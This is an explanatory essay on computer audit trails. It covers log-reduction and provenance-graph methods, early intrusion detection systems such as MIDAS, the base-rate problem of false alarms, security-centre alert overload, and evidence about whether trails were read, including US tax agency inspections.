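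There is better evidence that some kinds of record are more worth reading than others. Holeman and colleagues found that records of programs starting showed a successful attack most clearly, and that each exploit produced only about 15 of them on average. Network records were nearly twice as numerous and less conclusive. The test machines had no ordinary users, so these figures do not show how many harmless program starts a reader would have to get through on a busy machine. They do suggest that an administrator who can add only one class of record to FreeBSD's defaults should choose program starts.

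The reply is mainly an argument for reading selectively. A site that records broadly can run a query to give its reader an equally short list, and can go back to the rest of the trail when something turns up. Preselection is necessary only where the site lacks the capacity to write or store the full trail, or should not hold the information in it. These situations were common in the 1980s, and they still occur on very busy machines and with sensitive data such as the contents of web forms.

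## How can a recorded trail be cut down without losing what an investigator needs?

A site that records broadly needs software to pick out the important records afterwards. The National Computer Security Center assumed that audit trails would grow large enough to need such software and required the vendor to supply whatever reduction tool a system used. It expected the tool to combine a database query language with a report generator. The query language finds the records that meet certain conditions, and the report generator translates their codes into words and lays them out on a page.

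### Queries and ready-made reports

Brown gives an example of a typical request: display all failed file accesses by three named users between 0600 and 1200 today. The tool searches the trail and returns only the records that match all four criteria of event type, outcome, user and time.

Suppose these users work at the made-up site where each person generates one record a second, and they start at eight. By noon they have generated 43,200 records between them. If one record in ten is a failed file access, the query returns 4,320 records, which a reviewer could read in under two and a half hours. Reading the site's full trail for the day would take 100 working days.

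The administrator in Brown's example suspects that at least two of the users are exchanging information through a timing channel. One program can signal to another by opening and closing a file at agreed times while the other checks whether it is open. The query is useful because the administrator already has a theory, the names of three users and a time of day.

The same query would not expose Dan Devious's travel-expenses program, which copied Nick Naive's mail, because every access succeeded and Nick was not a suspect. A better query would list every program, other than the mail program, that opened one person's mail and then wrote to another person's directory. A database could run that query, but somebody would have to think of the trick first, and an empty result would show only that no record met the conditions.

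Ready-made reports spare the reader from inventing questions. Brown sketched tools for three kinds of site:

- On a mainframe whose security officer was not a programmer, the tool would offer fixed reports, such as one listing all unsuccessful attempts to open a file.
- On a large minicomputer whose security officer was a systems programmer, staff could write their own queries and report formats.
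- On a small machine that sent its records to a personal computer, the officer would choose from menus, and the software would turn the choices into a query.

A fixed report gives the officer a short list every week, which suits routine review. But the vendor decided what the report would cover before knowing anything about the site or its users.

A poor report does no lasting harm, because the records behind it are still there. Under an archived US defence requirement, *The operating system must not alter original content or time ordering*, any reduction tool must preserve the content and time order of the original records. According to the requirement, records altered in either way can no longer be used for forensic analysis, the reconstruction of what happened in an attack.

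### Why encoding doesn't help the reader

A site can encode the trail more compactly, which shrinks it without losing any information. The National Computer Security Center noted that this saves storage and the time needed to write the records, but adds time for encoding and decoding. The tool can decode the whole trail before a search or only the records that the search finds.

Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2018) measured a modern version of this saving in *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*. Their format lists each file name once at the start of the log and then refers to it by number. This made logs from five machines eight times smaller on average while keeping roughly the same information. As with ordinary compression, the number of events stayed the same.

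Brown had a more ambitious idea for highly structured systems. If a system could reach a certain state by only one route, it could record its arrival there and leave out the steps on the way. The tool would later work out the missing steps, so Brown thought "expansion tool" might be a better name for it. This would also save space, but a reader would still have to follow the full history.

To shorten an audit trail, a tool has to discard or combine records. By 1996 the problem of too many records was spreading to databases, which can hold several orders of magnitude more objects than an operating system. In *Auditing Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, Graubart, Wisseman and colleagues (1996) feared that auditing each object could make a trail impossible to interpret, and suggested highly sophisticated reduction tools as a possible solution. Such a tool needs a way to decide which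 records are redundant, and much of the later research uses provenance graphs for this.

### From a list to a graph

In a provenance graph, the nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections. Each event is an edge, an arrow that points in the direction information flowed and is labeled with the time of the event. The arrow runs from the file to the process when a process reads a file, and from the process to the file when it writes to one.

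The theft of Nick's mail then looks like this:

Nick's mail file → travel-expenses process → copy in Dan's directory

An investigator who finds the copy can run a backward trace, which follows the arrows in reverse to show where the contents might have come from. A forward trace from the mail file finds everything its contents might have reached. The software follows a path only if its steps happened in order from source to destination, since a program cannot pass on what it has not yet read.

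The graph shows possible influence, because audit records normally leave out the data a process read or wrote. The software therefore has to treat anything the process had read by then as a possible source of the copy.

### Merging a thousand reads

Suppose Dan's program reads the mail file in 1,000 small pieces and then writes the copy in one go. The system makes 1,001 records. *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) presents a rule that can merge the reads into one edge if nothing wrote to the mail file during the reads and nothing flowed out of the process between them. That leaves two edges. At two seconds each, a reader finishes in four seconds instead of about 33 minutes.

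After the merge, a forward trace from the mail still reaches Dan's copy, and a backward trace from the copy still reaches the mail. This is because the mail file had the same contents at the first and last reads, and the process had no opportunity to pass anything on between them.

Without these conditions, a merge could implicate the wrong person. Suppose a program reads a settings file at 9:00 and writes a report at 9:05. An intruder changes the settings at 9:07, and the program reads them again at 9:10. The separate records show that the intruder could not have influenced the report through this program. If the tool merged the two reads into one edge lasting from 9:00 to 9:10, a trace could run from the intruder through the settings file and the program to the report.

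Even a safe merge loses the number of reads and their exact times, though it may keep the times of the first and last. If each read had fetched a different message, the count would have helped Nick estimate how much mail Dan had taken. A detection program that looks for unusual numbers of reads would also lose its evidence, as would an administrator looking for a timing channel, because the signal lies in the timing of events that a merge treats as repeats.

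### How much the main methods remove

LogGC, a system that Lee, Zhang and Xu published in 2013, borrows the idea of garbage collection, in which software clears away data that is no longer used. If a program creates and then deletes a temporary file that no other program has touched, LogGC drops the records of that file. Lee, Zhang and Xu reported large reductions, but Hossain and colleagues point out that these depended on modifying each application so that the log showed where one unit of its work ended and the next began. This would be hard for a company that runs hundreds of applications from different vendors. In Hossain and colleagues' own data, fewer than 3% of operations involved files that were later deleted, so the method could have removed no more than that.

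Xu and colleagues' rule needs no changes to applications. It roughly halved the logs of dozens of Linux and Windows machines. When Hossain and colleagues reimplemented it and ran it on their five machines, it reduced the number of events by a factor of 1.8 on average.

The rule is conservative because it considers only the events immediately around one process. Suppose a program alternates between reading file A and writing to file B, 1,000 times each. Data flows out of the program between every two reads, so the rule leaves all 2,000 edges in place. But if A never changed, the reads after the first gave the program no new information.

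Hossain and colleagues therefore check whether an event gives a file or process a new possible origin. Their main method, full dependence, would reduce those 2,000 edges to two. A backward trace from any point still finds the same files and processes as it did before the reduction. So does a forward trace, if it starts at a moment when something new could have compromised the file or process it starts from.

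A looser variant, source dependence, preserves only the links to original sources, such as network connections and files that existed before recording began. Suppose two programs get all their data from the same website and both write to the same file. After the first write, the file already traces back to the website, so the method can drop the second program's write. An investigator would still find the website but might not learn that the second program had changed the file. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that this method can change the path a trace returns and make an attack harder to interpret.

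They tested both methods on two desktops from an attack exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and on the web, mail and file servers of a small university laboratory. The logs covered one to two weeks and held 2.8 million to 72.6 million events. Full dependence cut the number of events by a factor of 4.6 to 15.4, with an average of 7. Source dependence cut it by a factor of 5.4 to 19.1, with an average of 9.2.

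The paper also reports that full dependence made the log files 35 times smaller on average, but compact encoding accounts for a factor of eight. Removing events made the encoded files only about 4.4 times smaller. The reduction in events is the better measure for comparing how much each method helps someone reading the log.

Saving storage is still a motive for newer work, such as *DEHYDRATOR* (2025). But merging would save no space at a site that must keep its original records unaltered, as the archived defence requirement seems to demand, because the merged graph would be an extra working copy.

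### How much evidence survives

Designers of log-reduction methods had usually tested them by showing that an investigator could still work out what happened in a few chosen attacks from the reduced log. Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, thought this evidence anecdotal, because an investigator studying a different attack or asking a different question might need the discarded records. They proposed three measures of what a reduced log retains, each suited to a different kind of attacker.

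The lossless measure is the share of all events that remain:

1 − (events removed ÷ events in the original log)

The lossless measure is appropriate when an attacker may be using timing channels, since any event might then be part of the signal. The causality-preserving measure counts only events that carry a distinct flow of information under Xu and colleagues' rule. If a tool merges the 1,000 reads of Nick's mail into one, it keeps two of 1,001 events and scores 0.2% on the lossless measure but 100% on the causality-preserving one.

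The attack-preserving measure is narrower still, counting only distinct flows that occur in the attack and not in the program's normal behaviour. If a web server loads the same library every day, losing the record of it doing so during a break-in does not lower the score.

Michael and colleagues rebuilt the earlier methods and added one of their own, LogApprox. It condenses records of file reads and writes, which made up 89% of the events in their data, and leaves process and network connection records unchanged. For each process, it groups files with similar names, replaces the names with a pattern, and applies Xu and colleagues' rule as if the group were one file. A thousand temporary files from a web browser might become a single entry.

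They measured the reductions on a log from a later DARPA exercise. They carried out six known attacks to see what evidence survived, including break-ins through a web administration tool and a malicious advertisement shown in Firefox. Two of the researchers marked every event that followed from the attacker's entry. The last column below uses the attack-preserving measure. The paper gives one combined range for Hossain and colleagues' two methods.

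| Method | Reduction reported by its designers | Reduction on the DARPA log | Attack evidence kept in the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogGC, basic version | up to 77 times | 1.6 times | 96–99% |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.3–3.4 times | 1.3 times | 100% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full dependence | 4.6–15.4 times | 6.6 times | 7–94% |
| Hossain and colleagues, source dependence | 5.4–19.1 times | 11.2 times | 7–94% |
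| LogApprox | 1.7–2.9 times | 2.9 times | 100% |

The methods that removed the most from the trail also lost the most evidence. Hossain and colleagues' methods kept between 42% and 80% of the evidence in three of the attacks, and no more than 17% in two others. LogApprox kept all of the evidence while removing more of the trail than Xu and colleagues' rule did.

An investigator loses less than the low scores suggest. In the example where a program alternates between reading A and writing to B, all 2,000 events count as distinct under the causality-preserving measure. Full dependence keeps only two of them and scores 0.1%, but a trace still leads from A through the program to B. The measure counts surviving records, whereas Hossain and colleagues wanted to preserve the list of files, processes and connections that a trace finds.

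By that standard, their methods did well. In eight attack campaigns from an earlier exercise, the team's analysis had found 174 of the 176 relevant items listed by the attackers, and it found the same 174 after reduction. Traces of five further attacks also gave identical results with and without reduction. But these tests used the same kinds of trace that Hossain and colleagues had already proved their methods would preserve, so they do not show how an investigator with a different question would fare. For example, the reduced trail no longer shows how often a program returned to a file.

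The comparison also calls for caution because Michael and colleagues did not have the earlier teams' code, and they warn that their versions may differ from the originals. They describe both of Hossain and colleagues' methods as deleting one of two routes between a file and its origin when either would be enough. But Hossain and colleagues write that the optimisations behind their full-dependence program preserve every path that does not loop back on itself. The test may therefore have made that method look worse than the original program is.

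Xu and colleagues' rule was certain to score 100%, because the measures use that rule to define a distinct flow. LogApprox was built to do well on the attack-preserving measure, but its score on the causality-preserving measure fell as low as 36%. It can also discard information an investigator wants. If Dan's program had copied a thousand separate mail files with long, similar names, LogApprox could have replaced the names with one pattern, and Nick would not have known which messages Dan had taken.

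Michael and colleagues accept that six attacks are too few to establish that a method is safe. None of the six involved an attacker who steals data and then destroys the files involved, a case in which they expect LogGC to do worse. In a follow-up, Inam and colleagues identified some combinations of methods that work well together. But any such test has to assume what an investigator will need, and Olegård and Axelsson (2024), in *When is logging sufficient?*, write that little is known about what logs should contain to be useful after an attack. They think researchers have mostly filtered conventional logs instead of working out what to record.

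### Does a smaller trail take less time to read?

Reducing logs can help an investigation by letting a site keep them for longer. Michael and colleagues note that sites often delete logs after a few days because they take up so much space, while Hossain and colleagues are concerned with attacks that last for months. At the 11-fold reduction in the 2020 test, a disk that holds one week of full records could hold 11 weeks of reduced ones. An investigator who arrives two months after a break-in would probably prefer a sparse record of it to none.

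Reducing the number of events cuts the time needed for routine reading by the same factor, but not nearly enough for people to keep up. The Linux desktop in Hossain and colleagues' data produced 72.6 million events in two weeks. Full dependence reduced them to about 4.7 million, one of its best results. At two seconds per event, one person would need 326 working days to read them, compared with about 5,000 for the original. Keeping up with this one machine would still take more than 30 full-time readers.

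Investigators, however, start from something suspicious and run a trace instead of reading the whole graph. In the five attacks that Hossain and colleagues traced, each trace returned between 2 and 17 files, processes and connections, few enough to examine quickly. The traces returned the same number on the unreduced graph, so it was tracing, not the reduction, that left investigators with less to read.

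Reduction speeds up the computer's search. Michael and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple backward trace on a full log could take days. Hossain and colleagues' reduced graph of the Linux desktop fitted into 111 megabytes of memory, and a backward and a forward trace together took about a millisecond on a laptop. An investigator can therefore try many starting points in the time it used to take to try one.

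Some traces still return too much to read. A web browser that stays open all day takes in data from many sites, and each file it saves afterwards appears to depend on all of them. In their speed test, Hossain and colleagues stopped any forward trace that reached 10,000 items, though most ended before that.

A trace also needs a starting point, such as Nick noticing a copy of his mail in Dan's directory. A backward trace from that copy would lead him to the travel-expenses program almost at once. If nobody noticed it, the records of the theft would be among millions of others in the reduced trail, and the merge rule would not mark them as suspicious.

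## Could detection programs read the trail in people's place?

If nobody reads the trail, a program has to find the suspicious record where a trace can start. An intrusion detection system is a program that searches recorded activity for signs of an attack. Intrusion detection grew out of a complaint that audit trails did not serve their intended users.

Researchers most often cite James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) as the starting point for work on detection programs. The consultancy had studied the mainframes of an unnamed customer, where audit trails were produced weekly or monthly from accounting data. Most of the trails went to data-processing staff and few to the people who owned the data. The firm wrote that trails in general were rarely complete and "almost never geared to the needs of the security officers".

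### An exception report for the security officer

The firm proposed a program that would run once a day and do the following:

1. Select the records of people on a watch list. The firm expected a security office to have 50 to 100 cases in hand, some of them random choices.
2. Gather each person's records into one summary per session, the stretch of work between logging in and logging out.
3. Compare the session with the person's history on measures such as processor time, connection time and the amount of data transferred.
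4. Report the session if any measure is more than 2.58 standard deviations from that person's average, or if the session used a new combination of files.
5. Add the session to the history.

A standard deviation measures how far values usually stray from their average. The firm said about 5% of values would fall outside its limit, but the correct figure for a bell-shaped distribution is 1%. With four independent measures, about 4% of harmless sessions would appear in the report by chance alone.

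To show how habits differ, the firm counted five users' logins hour by hour on two days about 20 days apart. For each user, it squared the differences between the two days' hourly counts and added them up. Three users scored 0, 8 and 11, and the other two scored 41 and 107. A program that flagged high scores would have reported those two, although nothing was known against them except irregular hours.

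The firm also ranked intruders by how hard they would be to detect. A masquerader uses someone else's password, and the added activity should disturb that account's usual pattern. An authorised user who misuses his access may not disturb any pattern. A clandestine user is the hardest to detect because he has enough control of the machine to keep his actions out of the trail.

If Nick Naive had been on the watch list, the theft of his mail would probably have appeared in the exception report, because Dan Devious's travel-expenses program combined Nick's mail file with a file in Dan's directory, which was new for Nick's account. But the report would have been just as likely to list Nick for starting a new project. James P. Anderson Co. expected "nearly all such exceptional use" to be harmless, so it planned a second tool to list everything a suspect had done, in order, for a person to read.

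### Profiles and rules

By 1988, when Lunt surveyed the field in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, designers had developed two main approaches. One built a profile of each user's normal behaviour and flagged departures from it, as the 1980 report had suggested. The other flagged anything that matched a written description of an attack.

A profile can expose an attack nobody has seen before, but it works poorly for people with erratic habits. It also has to change as a user's work changes. IDES, a system under development at the research institute SRI International, gave old behaviour less and less weight, so a day's activity counted half as much after 50 days. A patient insider could exploit this by changing his habits gradually until the theft he was planning looked normal.

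Rules don't depend on a user's past behavior. A typical rule flags more than three failed logins in a row for the same user within five minutes as an attempted break-in. The rules come from security officers and known attacks, so they miss attacks the officers haven't thought of. Lunt pointed out that security officers had only limited expertise, and thought a program built on their rules would be better called a "security officer's assistant".

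One proposal in her survey would have suited Nick's case. Paul Karger suggested comparing the files a program asks for with the files it should need. A compiler should read a programmer's code and write its own output files, so its attempt to change the user's login file would stand out, as would a travel-expenses program's attempt to open mail. But for programs that users had written themselves, a user would have to supply the list of expected files. If that user was Dan, he could put Nick's mail on the list.

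### What the early trials found

The company Sytek recorded the commands that people typed on a Unix system and staged intrusions in the middle of their normal work. The intrusions included break-ins by outsiders and users posing as colleagues. Sytek chose 12 measures, such as the time of day and the owner of each file, each of which had flagged fewer than 15% of normal sessions on its own. Together they caught every staged intrusion but also flagged 40% to 70% of normal sessions.

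The false-alarm rate rose because the measures flagged different harmless sessions. If each of 12 independent measures flagged only 5% of them, the share flagged by at least one would be:

1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup> ≈ 46%

When Sytek widened the normal range for its four measures of command use, false alarms fell, but for two of the measures many more intrusions went undetected. Lunt, who had worked on the study, thought a longer training period would help, since each profile was based on very little data.

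A group at SRI led by Hal Javitz used four weeks of accounting records from two IBM mainframe systems. It built a profile of each user from the first two weeks and tested the profiles on the last two. It had no records of real intrusions, so it compared each user's jobs with other users' profiles and counted a mismatch as a detection. On one system, the best method detected over 90% of these simulated intrusions and wrongly flagged 6% or 7% of users' own jobs.

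The group estimated that daily updates and more security data could lower the false alarm rate to between 1% and 3%. At 1%, the method could shrink the trail a hundredfold and still detect about 95% of intrusions. One person could then read what was left at the hypothetical site whose daily trail takes 100 working days to read. At the 6% or 7% that SRI measured, the site would still need six or seven readers.

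The 95% figure is harder to trust than the hundredfold reduction, because treating another user's job as an intrusion only tests whether the program can tell two employees apart. This fairly models a masquerader who keeps his own working habits under a stolen name, but a careful masquerader would imitate his victim. The test also doesn't cover someone who misuses his own account.

TRW, a defence contractor, wanted to automate the work of an officer who leafed through huge printouts looking for trouble. It tested a trial program with 50 rules on 500 cases, one of which was a planted intrusion. The program found the intrusion, along with at least one problem that nobody had noticed. Its false-alarm rate was about 12%, so an officer would have had to check about 60 harmless cases to find the planted one. One intrusion is too few to establish a detection rate, since a program that catches only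 half of all intrusions would pass this test half the time. The false-alarm rate is more reliable because it rests on far more cases.

TRW also ran a prototype of its Discovery system alongside human investigators to look for impostors among the customers of a commercial data service. The company reported that the program produced leads faster and that its leads were more concise. This is better evidence of practical value than a staged test, although TRW was judging its own product and the investigators still had to follow up the leads.

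### MIDAS on Dockmaster

The National Computer Security Center also had its own audit trail to monitor, from Dockmaster, a Multics mainframe that provided electronic communications for more than 1,200 people who worked in computer security. The Center built the detection system MIDAS with help from SRI, partly because security officers were overwhelmed by audit printouts.

MIDAS ran on a separate machine. Dockmaster sent it each audit record, together with details of the commands people typed, and MIDAS compared them with about 40 rules. Some rules needed only one event, such as a failed login to an account called "root" or "superuser". Others used a profile of the user or of the whole system. A second layer of rules combined the results, so an unusual login time alone would not raise the alarm.

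The warnings came with reasons. In one sample, MIDAS flagged the user Colossus as a masquerader because he had logged in from an unusual place at 01:45, made too many errors and tried two invalid commands. An officer could check each reason against the trail.

MIDAS set low thresholds for suspicion. In an example from its developers, a user averages 38 system errors a session with a standard deviation of 20, so MIDAS treats a session with more than 58 as suspicious. That threshold is only one standard deviation above the average, and on a bell-shaped distribution about one session in six would exceed it. The developers tested MIDAS on 105 users for about 45 days. It reliably flagged 17 kinds of obvious attack activity, but the rules that relied on individual profiles were triggered too easily.

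The program processed about 425 records a minute, which was fast enough to keep up. Matching that rate would have taken about 14 people doing routine reading at two seconds a record. Later computers would make such programs far faster, but the false alarms were harder to fix.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a site has 10,000 sessions a day and one of them is hostile. A detector catches 95% of hostile sessions and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the optimistic end of SRI's estimate. On an average day it flags about 100 harmless sessions, and it usually flags the hostile one too.

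Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged session is hostile. It divides the probability that a session is both hostile and flagged by the probability that it is flagged for any reason:

P(hostile | flagged) = (0.0001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.94%

More than 99% of the alarms are false, even though the detector correctly clears 99% of harmless sessions. People tend to overlook how rare hostile sessions are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Catching every hostile session would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%.

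The next table applies the early false-alarm rates to the same 10,000 sessions, assuming a person needs five minutes to check each alarm. The comparison is rough because the trials counted different things (sessions, jobs and test cases).

| False-alarm rate | Harmless sessions flagged per day | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| SRI, best estimate: 1% | 100 | 8 hours |
| SRI, measured on one system: 6–7% | 600–700 | 50–58 hours |
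| TRW: 12% | 1,200 | 100 hours |
| Sytek: 40–70% | 4,000–7,000 | 333–583 hours |

At 1%, one full-time person could check every alarm. But that person would find about 100 harmless sessions for every hostile one, and might stop looking carefully.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) is mainly about how false alarms limit detection programs. Its example is a small site with a couple of dozen users, which has a million audit records and two attempted intrusions a day. Each attempt leaves ten records, so 20 records in a million are hostile. Even if the detector catches every hostile record, its false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches a more realistic 70% at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are real.

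If the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson accepted that an officer might have time to investigate them all, but believed the officer would learn to ignore them. He concluded that suppressing false alarms mattered more than recognising attacks. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more harmless records and intrusions would probably not increase as fast.

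The required rate depends on what the program judges. In the example with 10,000 sessions, half the alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000, ten times higher than Axelsson's standard allowed. He acknowledged how much he had assumed. Nobody had good figures for how often intrusions occurred, and he left open how many false alarms an officer would tolerate. In the abstract of his journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he was slightly more cautious, calling the necessary rate unattainable "perhaps in some cases".

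### Replies to the base-rate argument

Critics of this argument accept Bayes' rule but question its inputs. A designer can require two signs of trouble before raising an alarm, much as MIDAS did. If a second check is as accurate as the first and independent of it, only about one of the 9,999 harmless sessions triggers both. The hostile session triggers both 90% of the time, so nearly half the alarms are real.

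In practice, the checks often raise false alarms together. An employee on a business trip may innocently log in from a strange place at a strange hour and do unfamiliar work. An attacker can also avoid one of the two signs on purpose. Combining checks still helps, but less than calculated.

Another reply is to write better rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research attributing much of analysts' unnecessary work to rules that aren't specific enough. Many companies try to solve this by using machine learning to sort the alarms afterwards, which the same line of research calls an "end of pipe" solution. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false positives as thoroughly as successful detections. That seems sensible, since a designer can't remove a cause of false alarms without knowing what it is.

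The meaning of "false" is also in dispute. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, and then interviewed 21 people from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently gave false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. But the interviewees attributed most of these false positives to what they called benign triggers. For example, a tool might correctly report an outdated version of Java that the company keeps because an old system depends on it.

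This helps explain why staff in earlier interviews by Kokulu and colleagues did not see false positives as a major problem. A tool that reports a real weakness has worked properly, even if the company doesn't want to hear about it. The distinction matters to someone choosing or repairing a tool, but less to the person reading the alerts, who has to examine a benign trigger before dismissing it. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through senior contacts, mostly at security companies, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

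### How many alerts reach people?

The best numbers come from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, an unusually open centre where nine staff protect a network with more than 17,000 active users. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 115.6 million alerts from the centre's network monitoring tool between April 2018 and July 2022. They also had investigators' reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years, 11 of which happened during the period covered by the alerts.

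The tool produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01% of them were related to a successful attack. In the worked example, nearly 1% of flagged sessions were hostile, so by this count the tool's alerts were about a hundred times less informative. However, at least 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning harmless activity that matched a rule. The tool had therefore found what its rules described in at least three-quarters of cases.

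At five minutes each, 24,000 alerts would take 250 people a full working day, so nine people could not investigate them individually. From 2020 the centre used a router that automatically blocked the source of some alerts, so staff did not have to look at every one. They could also deal with many alerts together. When an intruder got into a badly configured database server in November 2021, the attack set off about 1,100 alerts, but 1,069 of them reported the same kind of login attempt, so an analyst who understood one of those could have understood them all.

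Yang and colleagues warn that their centre is not typical. Researchers connect to its open network from all over the world, which makes hostile connections harder to tell from legitimate ones. Their count is a minimum for that centre, since they had no access to alerts from the individual machines. Those alerts are the closest modern equivalent of the 1980s audit trail.

Other organisations report far fewer alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of security work, cites a median of roughly 100 a day and nearly 1,000 for the largest environments, although it also cites reports of well over 10,000. Some of these sources probably count every alert a tool produces, and others only those left after automatic filtering. At five minutes per alert, one analyst could check 100 in just over eight hours, while checking 1,000 in that time would take about ten analysts.

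Averages can also hide the worst days. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that the most serious failures come from sudden surges that overwhelm analysts. If the site with one analyst gets 1,000 alerts on a bad day, about 900 will wait until the next day, when another 100 arrive.

### Did the unread trail become an unread alert queue?

Security teams often report being overloaded. In slides for their study, Yang and colleagues cite a survey of 2,303 security staff in which 51% felt their team was overloaded. Security Magazine's *90% of SOC analysts believe current threat detection tools are effective* (2023) describes thousands of alerts a day, based on a survey of 2,000 analysts by Vectra AI, which sells detection software. But how overloaded a team feels doesn't show how many alerts it checks, since a team that ignores most of them may feel comfortable.

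A more useful measure is the "uninvestigated rate" in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), which is the share of alerts on which nobody reached a decision. A low rate would not show that anyone had read the alerts well, because a decision can still be careless. At the retailer Target in 2013, for instance, staff received a correct alarm about malware and took no action.

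On this evidence, some sites leave alerts unread and others don't. A centre with tens of thousands of alerts a day and a handful of analysts can't examine most of them individually. An organisation with 100 a day can read them all, whereas few sites could have read a full audit trail. Leaving alerts unread also does less harm than leaving the whole trail unread, because one attack often sets off many alerts and an analyst may need to notice only one. In the Illinois centre's records, staff detected 66% of the successful attacks on the same day. That figure covers only attacks the centre eventually found out about, and staff may have discovered some of them without the alerts.

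Detection programs also left people with a lot of work. In the same records, 65% of successful attacks needed more than one analyst to investigate, and the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average. Of the 20 respondents to the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 agreed that automated systems could not detect and analyse events without a human.

Staff who can't keep up with the alerts can also reduce them by adding exceptions to the rules, for example to ignore a program that keeps causing harmless alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. Adding exceptions resembles preselection, though the underlying records may survive for a later search. An exception made for Dan's program while it was harmless would still apply after he added the lines that copied mail.

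People read the rest of the trail even less than the alert queue. Designers of the early detection packages expected officers to inspect the logs as well, but according to Wetmore, most administrators relied only on the packages' conclusions. This is a general remark in a thesis abstract, not a count, but it is plausible because relying on the program would save an administrator time. When administrators do this, nobody is left to notice an attack that causes no alert. At the Illinois centre, the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks, so an analyst who read all 115.6 million alerts would still have missed those 4.

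## What is the evidence that audit trails went unread?

The claim that nobody ever examined most audit trails is about what people did, so the size of the trails alone can't settle it. A security officer with a trail too long to read in full could still have checked an extract every morning or run a query once a month, or could have left the tapes in a cupboard.

Nobody has properly tested whether audit trails went unread, which would mean taking a random sample of systems that kept them and checking whether a person or a capable program had ever gone through each system's records. The evidence consists of testimony from specialists, reports by government inspectors, and accounts of break-ins. These sources tend to feature failures, because an officer who reads the trail every week gives people little reason to write about it.

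The claim that audit trails went unread is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody examined them, or only that most records went unread or some scheduled reviews were missed. Suppose a system writes a million records a week, and its security officer reads a one-page summary of failed logins every Monday. Almost all the records go unread, but the officer does examine the trail. If he skips every second Monday, he breaks a rule requiring weekly review but still examines the trail 26 times a year.

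### What specialists said in the 1980s

In 1988 the developers of MIDAS, the detection program on the National Computer Security Center's own mainframe, described typical audit data as "feast or famine". Some systems recorded too little to reveal a break-in, while others produced more paper than the security officer could read. They thought preselection did not solve the problem, because even with the right records an officer would struggle to catch an intruder who spread his activity over several weeks. The officer would have to remember and connect too many entries.

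Their paper opens with a manager phoning the computer centre because an employee in marketing has discovered that someone used her account over the weekend. He demands to know why the staff never notice a break-in until somebody tells them. The head of the centre answers that he doesn't have enough people to go through the logs every day. Privately, he thinks even an army of workers couldn't make sense of them.

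The developers invented this conversation. It suggests what they expected other security specialists to find familiar, but it is not evidence of what any real centre did. Even in the story, the staff get out the weekend's logs once they know something is wrong.

The paper also describes an officer who tracked down a hacker after an attack on his company's payroll database. He looked only at sessions in the early hours, then at users whose network location kept changing, and picked out an account whose activity didn't feel right. Its owner admitted giving the password to his roommate. The developers don't name the company, and this may be another made-up example, but it describes someone successfully using selected parts of an audit trail.

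Lunt's survey, from the same conference, is more specific about routine work. The officer whose job TRW wanted to automate had huge printouts, with too much data to analyse thoroughly, and experienced officers were scarce. This is testimony that somebody read a trail badly, not that it went unread.

All these writers were building or promoting programs that would replace manual review, so they had a reason to describe it as hopeless. Lunt worked at SRI, which was developing IDES. But the Center had recommended weekly reviews only a year earlier, so it was awkward for its staff to say that officers could not cope.

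Lunt also described trails that programs were already examining. One system covered logins to MILNET and ARPANET, two early American computer networks, and reported daily on incidents in the previous day's records. Clyde Digital Systems sold a package that could record everything passing between a user's terminal and the machine and then rank users by risk. The company's founder reported that the package had detected numerous acts of misconduct, some of them criminal. He was praising his own product, and the survey gives no count, but customers could hardly have learned of the misconduct unless someone had looked at the results.

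The 1980 report by James P. Anderson Co. is closer to direct observation, because the firm had looked at who received audit trails, though for only one customer. Most went to data-processing staff, who may have read them for their own purposes, such as finding faults or charging for computer time. The testimony makes it likely that many officers could not read their trails thoroughly, but none of it includes a figure for how many trails went unread.

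### What inspectors found at the US tax agency

There is much better evidence about the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, because its auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), has repeatedly examined how the IRS uses its audit trails. The IRS had an unusually good reason to read them. The Taxpayer Browsing Protection Act of 1997 made it a crime to deliberately inspect taxpayers' records without authorisation, and when an employee with a valid password looks up a neighbour's tax return, the audit trail may be the only evidence.

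The IRS reported audit trails as a material weakness, a serious fault in its controls, in the 1997 financial year (TIGTA, 2020). *The Internal Revenue Service Can Improve Software-Based...* found that only two of the agency's operating divisions recorded and reviewed the audit trails of their local networks nationally. Those two checked only who had gained access to the networks and applications, and no division reviewed what people had done once they were in.

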